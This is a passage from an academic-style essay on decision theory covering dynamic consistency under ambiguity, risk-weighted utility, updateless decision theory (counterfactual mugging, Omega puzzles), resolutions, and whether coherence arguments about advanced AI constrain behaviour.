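Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected to the second step of Hammond's argument. He compared consequentialism to "snipping" the decision tree just before the current choice and throwing the rest away. An agent that violates expected utility does not evaluate the branches separately to begin with, so it has no reason to start halfway through. For Machina, a risk that came to nothing is gone because the agent has already borne it, but it may still be relevant to the agent's choice. In the first game, the agent was content to bet on black because yellow would also have won. Insisting that yellow stopped mattering once the agent learned that the ball was not yellow assumes what Hammond set out to prove.

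The charge of circularity has some technical support. Siniscalchi notes that consequentialism and dynamic consistency are together equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with Savage's rule for updating preferences. Hammond's argument might still persuade someone who finds consequentialism and dynamic consistency more obvious than the sure-thing principle, but it gives an agent that already rejects the sure-thing principle little reason to change its mind. A theory can therefore combine any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and a fully general account of attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

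Al-Najjar and Weinstein try to avoid circularity by using Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality. Under this test, a choice is rational if the agent does not regret it after someone explains it without giving the agent new information. People who judge an event less probable than one of its parts usually feel embarrassed when they see the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect Ellsberg's agent to be just as embarrassed when it learns that its preferences lead it to avoid information or to let a sunk cost affect its choice.

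Siniscalchi accepts the test but thinks it favours the agent. He argues that we should give the agent as long as it likes to reconsider, and that if it still stands by its preferences, critics who find them embarrassing are only reporting their own tastes. But he holds that rational preferences must be transitive and must not lead to dominated choices, so he agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that naive choice is irrational.

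Al-Najjar and Weinstein also disagree with Siniscalchi about commitment. They see nothing wrong with a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes, because he can't argue himself out of an addiction. But they think an agent makes up its way of thinking about an urn to help it decide, and can change it if it dislikes the results. Siniscalchi replies that an agent that disliked the results would already have done so, and that the preferences that remain after reflection are ones it accepts. He sees no useful way to separate legitimate urges from illegitimate ones. This is a good defence of an agent that has thought the matter through, but an assessor would need evidence that it has. Most people who prefer "black or yellow" have probably never considered what they would do after the news.

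Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that the preference is a habit people carry over from ordinary life. When someone offers us a bet, they often know more than we do or can influence the odds, so being wary makes sense. In a laboratory, nobody can alter the urn, so the same wariness is a mistake. Siniscalchi doubts that so many subjects in so many countries could be making this mistake, and he mentions experiments designed to rule it out.

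Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions whether the agent is inconsistent. The standard argument assumes that the agent planned for exactly two reports, "yellow" and "not yellow". If it also thought it might hear nothing, or hear the exact colour, its earlier choice of "black or yellow" was not a plan for the case of "not yellow" alone. Betting on red in that case therefore need not contradict the earlier choice. On Hill's account, such an agent will refuse information only if accepting it would compromise other information it expected to receive.

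This does not help an agent that understood the rules of the first game and preferred "black or yellow" anyway. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent agent that plans for exactly two reports cannot have Ellsberg's preferences. Its beliefs would have to be rectangular, meaning that any chance it allows for "not yellow" can be combined with any chance it allows for red given "not yellow". Al-Najjar and Weinstein show why this gives a wrong result for the urn. The chance of "not yellow" could be as low as 1/3, if there are no black balls. The chance of red given "not yellow" could also be as low as 1/3, if there are 60 black balls. Combining them gives a 1/9 chance of red, but the agent knows that this chance is 1/3. Hill's argument is more useful when the agent did not know what it would be told. An assessor then has to find out which reports the agent was expecting before calling it inconsistent.

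### Risk, and the machine test again

An agent can also have reason to refuse information when it knows all the odds. Campbell-Moore and Salow use a version of Maurice Allais's 1953 puzzle. Someone holds one of 100 lottery tickets, each equally likely to be drawn, and has to choose between the first two lotteries below, or between the last two.

| Ticket drawn | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
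| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is safe, but prefer L4 to L3. This violates the sure-thing principle, since the lotteries in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and on those tickets L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that people with such preferences can be rational. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more. If utility equals money, this second function makes L1 worth 1,000 and L2 worth 0.99² × 1,000 +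 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1. L3 is worth 12.1 and L4 is worth 20, so the agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as Allais described.

Now suppose that an agent choosing between L1 and L2 can first find out whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, L2 becomes worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent will choose it. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing L2, which the agent currently thinks is worse, so it would rather not know. Buchak's explanation is that true evidence can lead someone to choose a worse act than they otherwise would have. This would happen if the agent held ticket 1. An agent that maximizes expected utility always finds this risk worth taking, but one that cares more about safety may not.

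Buchak suggested that refusing evidence might be an epistemic failing even if it serves the agent's goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this. They think a rational attitude to risk should also apply to the pursuit of accurate beliefs, and avoiding evidence can then be the better way to pursue them. They leave open whether we should accept this result or reject the attitude to risk that leads to it. Bradley and Steele (2015) face a similar choice over agents with imprecise credences, and favour theories that merely permit such agents to avoid free evidence.

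An agent with such an attitude to uncertainty still has no excuse for reading a result and leaving its credences unchanged. In *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) argue that if considerations of accuracy support any way for risk-sensitive agents to update their beliefs, it is conditionalization, as for everyone else.

Buchak's formula also gives a partial defence of the agent that reads "sound" and replaces the machine part. Suppose its credences are the same as before but r(p) = p³, which makes it strongly averse to risk. Replacing the part is worth 70. Using the 90% test gives it a 0.04 chance of 0, a 0.42 chance of 70 and a 0.54 chance of 100, so following the test is worth

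0.96³ × 70 + 0.54³ × 30 ≈ 66.7.

The agent therefore does better to replace the part without taking the test, even if the test is free. But if it saw a "sound" result, running the machine would be worth 0.931³ × 100 ≈ 80.7, and it would want to run it. A sophisticated agent would refuse the test. If someone showed a resolute agent the result anyway, it would lower its credence in a fault to 0.07 and still replace the part as planned.

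With r(p) = p², following the test is worth about 73.3, so that agent should accept and use a free test but should not pay 5 for it. Neither attitude to risk explains why an agent would buy the test for this choice and then replace the part whatever the result, since that plan is still dominated by replacing the part without buying the test.

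## Agents that decide in advance not to act on what they learn

Even an agent with no dislike of risk or ambiguity can have a reason to keep to a plan after learning something that counts against the plan. This can happen to an ordinary expected utility maximizer when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent is going to do. The agent may then fully believe what it has learned but act as if it had not learned it.

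### Paying after the coin has landed

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagines Omega, a being that predicts people's choices and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. On tails, Omega asks for the $100. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and will never meet Omega again.

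Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs 100 and gains nothing. This conflict arises even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. If its predictions are right with probability q whatever the agent plans, the plan to pay is worth 5,000q − 50 and the plan to refuse is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is the better plan whenever q is above 0.505.

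The conflict cannot arise in the machine example because what the agent does after one test result does not affect what it gets after the other. In Nesov's game, the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. An agent that sees tails and conditionalizes no longer counts the heads payoff, which was its only reason to pay.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent game without a supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But Bob understands how Alice thinks, so if she would show a low card, he will infer that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents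 on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only answer 0.5, and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, she does better to plan on always hiding her card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents once she sees that it is low.

### How updateless decision theory works

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), is a general rule for following the better plan in such cases. Dai treats an agent as an algorithm that takes its memories and perceptions as input and returns an output. The agent considers every world it thought possible at the start, works out how each would go if it returned a given output to that input, and picks the output with the highest average value, weighting each world by its starting credence. It never sets a world's probability to zero because of what it has observed.

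In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with nothing in one world and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. The agent pays, because refusing would leave it with only $100 in both worlds.

Such an agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones, and has to state the probability that the next will be red. After one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that conditionalized. Its answer to "one red ball so far" affects its score only in worlds where the first ball was red, so the other worlds don't affect which answer is best, even though the agent hasn't updated. For the same reason, an updateless agent in the machine example runs the machine after a "sound" result and replaces the part after a "faulty" one,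 since that plan is worth 83.4.

Dai's original algorithm chose an output only for the input it had received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version in which the agent first finds the best complete plan f*, a function from inputs to outputs, and then returns f*(X) on receiving input X. Choosing a complete plan would not be enough if the agent had already conditionalized. An agent that is certain of tails will value "pay on tails" at −100 whether it treats paying as a single act or as part of a plan. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that, to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act, an agent must choose a decision rule and evaluate that rule without conditioning on its observations.

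### Two kinds of consistency

In the mugging, we can judge an agent by whether it follows its earlier plan or by whether it does what is best by its updated credences. An act can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose three agents learn about the game before the toss, and the coin lands tails.

| Agent | Plan | Act after tails | Keeps to its plan | Acts best by its updated credences | Value before the toss |
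|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuse | No | Yes | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuse | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Updateless | Pay | Pay | Yes | No | 4,950 |

*Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the LessWrong wiki, calls the standard decision theories dynamically inconsistent here, because an agent that follows them refuses to pay Omega but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* objects that a sophisticated agent is consistent even though it refuses, because it foresees that it will not pay and so never plans to.

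The sophisticated agent meets both standards only by settling for a worse plan. If it could change its decision rule before the toss, it would adopt one that has it pay. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses Skyrms's term "self-recommending" and says that such an agent's rule is not self-recommending, because the agent would do better by its own standards if it followed a different rule.

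The updateless agent violates only the second standard, and it knows how the coin landed. If a bookie offered it a bet on the result, it would bet on tails, because betting on tails after seeing tails is part of its best plan. The Dutch book against agents that fail to conditionalize would therefore not work on it. An assessor who looked only at its payment to Omega might wrongly conclude that it did not know the result.

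The agent also did not judge the coin relevant to its choice between paying and refusing. The result has credal relevance, since it settles how the coin landed. But the agent would have chosen to pay on tails if Omega had asked it before the toss, so when it learns that the coin landed tails, it learns only that it is time to pay. It would give nothing to learn the result before deciding.

The machine example has the same structure if, before the test, an insurer pays a bonus worth 20 to any agent it predicts will replace the part even after a "sound" result. If the insurer's predictions are perfect, always replacing the part is worth 90 and acting on the test result is worth 83.4. After a "sound" result, the agent already has the bonus, and running the machine is worth 23.1 more than replacing the part, but an updateless agent replaces the part anyway. If the predictions are right less than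 about 84% of the time, the agent should act on the test result instead.

In Nesov's own version, the agent has no chance to plan, because it first hears of the game after the toss. If it refuses, it departs only from the plan it would have made. Under Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, which closely resembles Dai's, an agent should do whatever its initial credences and utilities would have led it to bind itself to do, if it had been able to. The agent needs no earlier commitment or special willpower. A hypothetical plan of this kind cannot support the accusation that an agent abandoned its own plan, which requires evidence of a plan the agent really had.

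### Why pay for a world that is not actual?

The most obvious objection to paying is that the agent already knows the coin landed tails. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the payment as a tax for the benefit of a world that does not exist. It accepts that a sufficiently capable agent would choose to become something like an updateless agent, but only for future decisions. This gives the agent reason to honour bargains about coins not yet tossed, but not to ignore what it already knows. The post also asks what the agent should do if Omega keeps demanding more money based on the same toss.

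One reader of Nesov's post replied that if you want to be the sort of person who pays in this situation, you have to pay when it arises. This argument is persuasive before the toss, but someone who has just seen tails may no longer want to be that sort of person.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent that chooses policies outperforms one that conditions on its observations whenever the two differ. The policy-choosing agent can always adopt the policy of responding to each observation as the other agent would, but the other agent cannot always imitate it. The argument holds if we compare the agents by their starting credences, but the objector rejects that comparison.

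Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a related case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. There are two transparent boxes. A reliable predictor always puts a thousand dollars in the first, and puts a million in the second if it expects the agent to take only that box. People who take only the second box nearly always leave with a million, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Schwarz still thinks taking both is rational, because whatever someone sees in the boxes, taking both gets them a thousand dollars more.

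The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 after either result, and one that always refuses ends up with nothing. The plan to refuse is therefore dominated, although each payment still looks like a loss of $100 at the moment of choice. This argument doesn't apply to Nesov's game, because if the coin lands tails, an agent that pays ends up $100 poorer than one that refuses. The case for paying in that game depends entirely on the weight the agent gives to heads.

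The philosopher William MacAskill devised a much harsher test. In the version given in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover the agent's home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. Omega has put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb. Otherwise, it has left the left-hand box empty. Omega's predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent looks in the left-hand box and sees a bomb.

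A plan to take the left-hand box in this situation almost certainly avoids both the bomb and the glitter. Functional decision theory, which *Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality, therefore requires the agent to take that box and burn to death. Many philosophers consider this a decisive objection to the theory. *Reframing* proposes treating the verdict as a matter of commitment, or loyalty to one's past self, and using ordinary decision theory to judge which act is rational. It recommends making a general commitment of this kind as early as possible.

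This proposal usefully keeps the two standards separate. We can say that the agent with the bomb is following its plan and that its act is terrible by its current credences, without calling the act rational. But the proposal is less helpful to someone who never made the general commitment and meets Omega only after the toss.

### Which starting credences?

An updateless agent also has to decide which credences to plan by. Meacham reports that several people have asked why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences when it now has better ones. He replies that if by "reasonable" they mean maximizing expected utility by current credences, they are assuming that his theory is wrong. If they are asking why we should accept the theory, he answers that we should to the extent that it gives the right verdicts. Cases like the bomb make it hard to be confident that it does.

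Meacham considers three readings of "initial credences". The agent's first credences in life would be an arbitrary choice. The credences it ought to have with no evidence and the initial credences of an ideal subject in its situation are both better candidates. But the agent may never have held either of these sets of credences. If so, the plan they support does not record what the agent once judged relevant, and an assessor cannot use it to show that the agent has gone against its own judgement.

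The choice matters even in the mugging. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent starts with probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega. The plan to pay Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p), and the plan to refuse is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Even after meeting Omega, an updateless agent must take into account the possibility of No-mega, which an agent that updates would ignore.

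An agent's starting credences may leave out some possibilities. Demski and Garrabrant note that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. *Open-minded updatelessness* deals with agents that lack this foresight. It uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a driver gets 10 if only her opponent swerves, 2 if only she does, and −50 if they crash. She plans never to swerve, expecting her opponent to predict this and give way. But he keeps coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict.

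A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan, while an open-minded one asks what credence it should have given this possibility at the start and follows the best plan by that revised credence. If the credence is c, never swerving is worth 10 − 60c. Swerving when her opponent does not is worth 2, because ordinary opponents will predict it and hold their course. She should therefore swerve if c is above about 0.13. But an ordinary opponent who foresees this can hold course just to make her consider the possibility, and she will get 2 instead of 10. The post shows that an agent cannot in general both follow the best plan by its revised credences and be safe from this kind of exploitation. It favors following the revised credences, even if the agent is sometimes exploited.

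Soto sees a more general trade-off. An agent that lets its acts depend more on what it learns can respond better to its real circumstances, but it also gives others more scope to manipulate it. He argues that no rule can settle which information to act on without relying on the agent's own credences, so agents that start with different credences may commit themselves to plans that clash. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to develop this family of theories, replied that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it can learn anything and respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, as his trade-off concerns which information to use rather than which to learn.

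Another problem with a broad set of starting credences is that an updateless agent might spend its life obeying imaginary gods it once thought faintly possible. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replies that ordinary Bayesian agents can have this problem too if, for instance, they start out fairly confident that a god will reward them after death for not eating apples. This is a fair answer for gods that no evidence could rule out, but a weaker one for gods that the agent's evidence has already ruled out, since an agent that conditionalizes can ignore them. *Pitfalls* therefore recommends that an agent first learn a good deal about its own world, then commit itself based on fairly recent beliefs.

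### Resolutions and stubbornness

People also decide in advance to disregard things when nobody is predicting them. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, points out that someone who acts on a past decision is still in rational control of what she does. The decision does not take control of her like a mechanism when the time comes, but it does seem to have authority over her.

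Michael Bratman argues that plans should be stable because we don't have time to think everything through at the moment of action, and because we and other people need to be able to rely on what we will do later. Plans that we reopened at every new thought would not help with either. Suppose the agent has read "sound" and scheduled the machine to run. Reconsidering would lose 3 in production and has a one-in-twenty chance of revealing a mistake that would save 40 if corrected. The expected gain is only 2, so the agent should keep to the plan, even on the rare occasion when there is a mistake to find.

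Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form to withstand inclinations they expect to have later. Temptation often changes a person's judgement as well as her desires. Someone who has resolved to go running before breakfast may come to think, in a warm bed, that she needs the sleep more. If she reconsidered, she would stay in bed. Holton argues that it can be rational for her not to reconsider. She can be aware of how tempting the bed is without reopening the question of whether to run.

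A resolution of this kind differs from the updateless agent's plan because the person who keeps it distrusts his later credence, whereas the updateless agent pays even though it is certain that the coin landed tails. Suppose the operator of the machine reads "sound" in the afternoon and resolves to run it overnight. He knows from experience that when he is tired he takes every rattle for a fault, and that he hears rattles on 80% of nights with a sound part and 90% with a faulty one. A rattle should therefore raise his credence in a fault only from 0.069 to 0.077, and running the machine would still be worth 92.3. At three in the morning he hears a rattle and feels 50% sure that the part is faulty. By that credence, running is worth 50 and he should replace the part. He keeps to his resolution because he has good reason to distrust the credence.

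The operator's resolution should therefore be acceptable even on the time-slice view, because he can treat his afternoon opinion as advice from someone more alert. On that view, the updateless agent has no reason to pay, since its earlier self knew less about the coin than it does now. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, warns that someone who thinks this way, regarding his later selves as separate from him, will try to manage them when he could reason with them as partners.

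The operator would be stubborn if he also ignored a temperature gauge that showed the machine overheating. He disregarded rattles because they reveal little about the part and he judges them badly when tired, and neither reason applies to the gauge. To tell a resolution from stubbornness, an assessor can ask whether the agent foresaw this kind of information and already had a reason to set it aside before it arrived. Evidence from the time of the resolution is better than an explanation the agent gives afterwards.

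An agent that bought the machine test to help it choose would struggle to meet this condition, because a reason to ignore the result would also have been a reason not to buy the test. It could still have resolved to ignore something else, such as its own nervousness on reading "sound", and that resolution would have led it to run the machine.

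## Whether the standard can be stated without circularity

Whether an agent has an excuse usually depends on what it believed and wanted, and an assessor rarely has direct evidence of either. Economists often infer preferences from choices, and philosophers often infer credences from the bets a person would accept. Both methods assume that the agent is coherent, because an incoherent agent's choices do not fit any single set of beliefs and goals. An assessor who infers an agent's beliefs and goals this way, and then uses them to judge the same choices, will always find the agent coherent. (Machina accused Hammond of a different circularity, that of building expected utility into the premises of an argument for it.)

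A conditional verdict can avoid this circle. For example, an assessor might say that the agent was irrational if it cared only about money and the machine. The verdict could be wrong about a particular agent, but it is not circular if the assessor has evidence for the condition other than the conduct being judged.

### Three readings of the same conduct

Suppose the assessor knows only that the agent paid 5 for the machine test, read "sound", and replaced the part.

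The agent might value buying tests, which would explain the purchase even if the result is no use to it. But like the agent that bought a test for its insurer, it would still do better to run the machine once the test reports "sound". To explain why it replaced the machine instead, the assessor has to add a further assumption, such as that the agent believes the tester is worthless.

Or the agent might take "sound" to mean "faulty", perhaps because it thinks someone wired the display backwards. On reading "sound", its credence in a fault should then rise to 0.86, and it should replace the part. It need not be sure of this. If r is its credence that the display is backwards, its credence that the part is sound after reading "sound" is

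(0.54 − 0.48r) / (0.58 − 0.16r),

which is below 0.70 when r is above about 0.36. But an agent this unsure of the display would not pay 5 for the test just to help it choose. To explain both the purchase and the replacement, r has to be at least about 0.77. If the agent also values buying tests, 0.37 is enough, so two mildly odd assumptions can do the work of one extreme one.

Finally, the agent might treat this occasion as different from all others. Perhaps it most wants to replace this part, on this date, after reading this word.

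| Reading | Explains the purchase | Explains the replacement | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values buying tests | Yes | No | Turning down a cheap test |
| Takes "sound" to mean "faulty" | Yes | Yes | Replacing the part after "faulty" as well |
| Counts this occasion as unlike any other | Yes | Yes | None |

No further conduct can refute the last reading, because the assessor can extend it to cover whatever the agent does next.

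### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used a general version of the last reading to criticise an argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, a highly capable system will avoid dominated choices, so it will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals in ways that could endanger people. Shah replied that maximising expected utility, by itself, doesn't restrict behaviour at all.

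To show this, take any policy π, which gives an act for each history h, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it gets less. The construction needs a small change if the agent's acts affect how long it runs. Suppose π leads the agent to shut down after three steps, for a total of 3. An agent that departed from π once, and so ran for ten steps, would get 9. We can prevent this by giving the agent 0 at every step from its first departure onwards.

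If the agent buys the test and replaces the part whatever the result, this utility function makes that the best plan. The plan was dominated earlier only because we assumed that the agent's utilities depended on money and on what happened to the machine.

This utility function is arguably useless for prediction, because it amounts to a list of the agent's acts and nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent will do. We could require an interpretation to predict the agent's behaviour more compactly than such a list. Shah replied to a similar proposal that which interpretation predicts best depends partly on how much the observer knows. Many people find it easiest to predict a laptop by treating it as if it had goals. This is a good reason not to infer too much from a successful prediction, but the requirement still excludes excuses that an assessor can write only after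 the agent has acted.

### States and whole histories

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what coherence could mean for an agent observed over time. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences at one moment among lotteries with known probabilities. But an observer sees a single series of acts, which the agent bases on probabilities the observer may not know.

Ngo considered two definitions, one with preferences over states, which are snapshots of the whole world at one moment, and one with preferences over histories, which are complete sequences of states and acts. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Her preferences appear circular if they are over states, but if they are over histories, she may simply like round trips.

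The definition in terms of histories fails because any behavior could satisfy it. Whatever the agent does, the resulting history could be the one it ranked highest.

The definition in terms of states excludes some reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one time doesn't show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier years could be missing or false. It is also hard to show that an agent is incoherent under this definition. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state, since the traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip.

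If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we suspect that her preferences are inconsistent. By the second offer, however, she remembers refusing the first. We usually assume that this memory doesn't matter to her, but no axiom of coherence requires that assumption.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Ngo suggests that the best we can do is call an agent coherent if all its acts would be best given some prior and some coherent preferences, assuming that it conditionalizes. But such a prior exists for any finite series of acts. In the machine example, the agent could believe that the display is normally reliable but is backwards on exactly the days when the agent replaces the part after "sound". We could require a reasonable prior, but there is no agreement on what makes a prior reasonable. Ngo concludes that formal coherence predicts behaviour poorly, and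 prefers Shah's informal and openly subjective idea of goal-directedness.

Ngo's argument shows that behaviour alone cannot establish that an agent is irrational when its beliefs, its goals and the description of its options are all left open. An assessor who has independent evidence about some of these may still be able to judge the agent irrational.

### What a choice is a choice between

Economists debated a similar problem much earlier. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

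*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. This violates a standard consistency condition, under which someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it when other options are removed. But her behaviour makes sense once we know that she thinks it rude to take the last apple.

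In the second example, a person would accept tea at a distant acquaintance's home but would stay away if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about her host from the extra option. An observer who overlooks this could accuse her of inconsistency when she has made good use of what she learned.

Bossert and Suzumura show how to keep a consistency test in cases like the apple. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option the norm forbids choosing from that menu. Given the norm, an agent's choices are rationalizable if, for some preference relation, the agent chooses from each menu exactly those permitted options that rank at least as high as every other permitted option. The norm against taking the last apple forbids the apple when the only alternative is nothing, but it allows either apple when there are two, so the guest's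 choices pass the test.

The definition allows any norm that leaves at least one option on each menu, even one that forbids everything except what the agent chose. Any choices would pass under a norm like that. The test therefore avoids circularity only if the assessor identifies the norm independently of the agent's choices. For example, if the agent says that a safety rule forbade it to run the machine that week, the assessor can look for the rule in the handbook.

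*Rational choice* proposes a criterion that refers only to choices. Suppose an agent's choices would allow it to reach an outcome through a series of decisions. The agent is rational only if it would also have been willing to choose that outcome directly from all the outcomes the series could have led to. This criterion does not include the condition that the dinner guest violated, but it does restrict the agent with the machine. If that agent could end up with a replaced part and a bill for 5, it should be willing to choose that outcome directly even when it could have the same replacement without the bill. An agent that values buying tests might well choose it, but one that bought the test only to help make this decision would not.

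To apply the criterion, we need to know what the agent would choose in a situation that may never arise. We also have to decide which outcomes count as the same, such as whether a replacement that follows a test is a different outcome from a replacement without one.

John Broome's example of Maurice brings out the difficulty. As Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes it, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences appear to be intransitive. But Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering. We can then treat staying at home as two outcomes, depending on the alternative:

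home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

Once the outcomes are divided more finely, there is no longer a cycle. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* criticises attempts to protect requirements such as transitivity from counterexamples in this way. Broome worries that if we can always divide outcomes more finely, transitivity rules nothing out.

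The strategy can also excuse obvious mistakes. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* discusses this problem using an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people how to respond to a disease that threatened 600 lives. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain when the options are described as lives saved, but prefer a gamble when the same options are described as deaths. If "200 people live" and "400 people die" counted as different outcomes, these preferences would be consistent.

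Broome offers two ways to limit the strategy. We could treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow finer distinctions but require the agent to be indifferent between outcomes when their difference doesn't justify a preference. He thinks moderate Humeans can't accept either, because they hold that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another. Both proposals forbid some preferences for reasons other than inconsistency.

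Either remedy would let an assessor reject the excuse that the agent wanted to replace the part on this particular date. To do so, the assessor would have to judge that a date by itself is no reason to replace a part. That judgment seems safe enough, but it makes the charge of irrationality depend partly on the assessor's view of what is worth caring about, so the charge is no longer purely structural.

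James Dreier proposes asking the agent instead. Maurice's cyclic preferences can be rational if he cares whether he stayed at home instead of going mountaineering, but not if he simply hadn't noticed the cycle. Dreier suggests checking whether Maurice would rather stay at home, having been offered Rome, than go mountaineering, though Maurice could never actually face this choice.

Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. The alternative affects how she feels about Rome, but not how she feels about staying at home. She may therefore fail Dreier's check, although her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou accepts that such a check can provide evidence that an agent is rational, but denies that it settles whether she is. He argues that when we apply decision theory,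 we assume we have already described everything relevant to the agent, so we cannot use the theory to test whether that description is right.

An assessor may only need evidence, though. Asking the machine's operator before the test whether the date matters would be a good start, and the standard would still come from the agent.

### Differences that someone could care about

Wei Dai replied to Ngo with a more general way of grouping outcomes, which treats two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. An optimization process is anything that selects for certain results, such as evolution or a person with a goal. If a robot twitches at random, for example, nobody is likely to care about the exact sequence, so histories with slightly different twitches count as the same outcome. No utility function over these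 outcomes can favour the twitches the robot actually made.

We could group the machine's histories by cost, output and injuries, and ignore the date. This would exclude Shah's utility function, but not an agent that values having a test certificate, since insurers care about certificates. It also would not affect the excuse that the display is backwards, because that excuse concerns the agent's beliefs.

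The assessor has to supply the list of things that someone could care about. Shah objected that once we rely on facts about which goals are likely, the coherence theorems contribute little to the conclusion. This objection matters if we want to deduce goals from intelligence alone, but it matters less to an assessor, who can accept a verdict that depends on an assumption about the agent's goals and look for evidence that the assumption holds. How the agent came to exist may provide some of that evidence. If engineers trained a maintenance system by rewarding it for the machine's output, it is less likely to have a preference about dates that reduces output, because training would have tended to remove it.

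### Caring only about the final state

John Wentworth and David Lorell avoid Shah's construction by supposing that the agent's utility depends only on the state at a final time T. In their toy theorem, each act leads to a known next state, and some policies cannot be optimal unless the agent values all final states equally.

The proof works backwards from the end.

1. The value of a state S at time t is the value of the best state the agent can reach next:

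V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), taken over every S′ that the agent can reach from S.

2. An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value.

3. Suppose that from one state the agent could move to A or B and chooses A, while from another state at the same time it has the same options and chooses B. If both choices are optimal, A and B must have equal value.

4. Follow the policy from A and from B to the end. The two final states it reaches must also have equal value.

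5. If inconsistencies of this kind link all the final states together, all of them must have equal value.

Conversely, if the inconsistencies don't link all the final states, we can group the linked ones and rank the groups consistently with the agent's choices. The policy is then optimal for some utility function that doesn't assign every final state the same utility.

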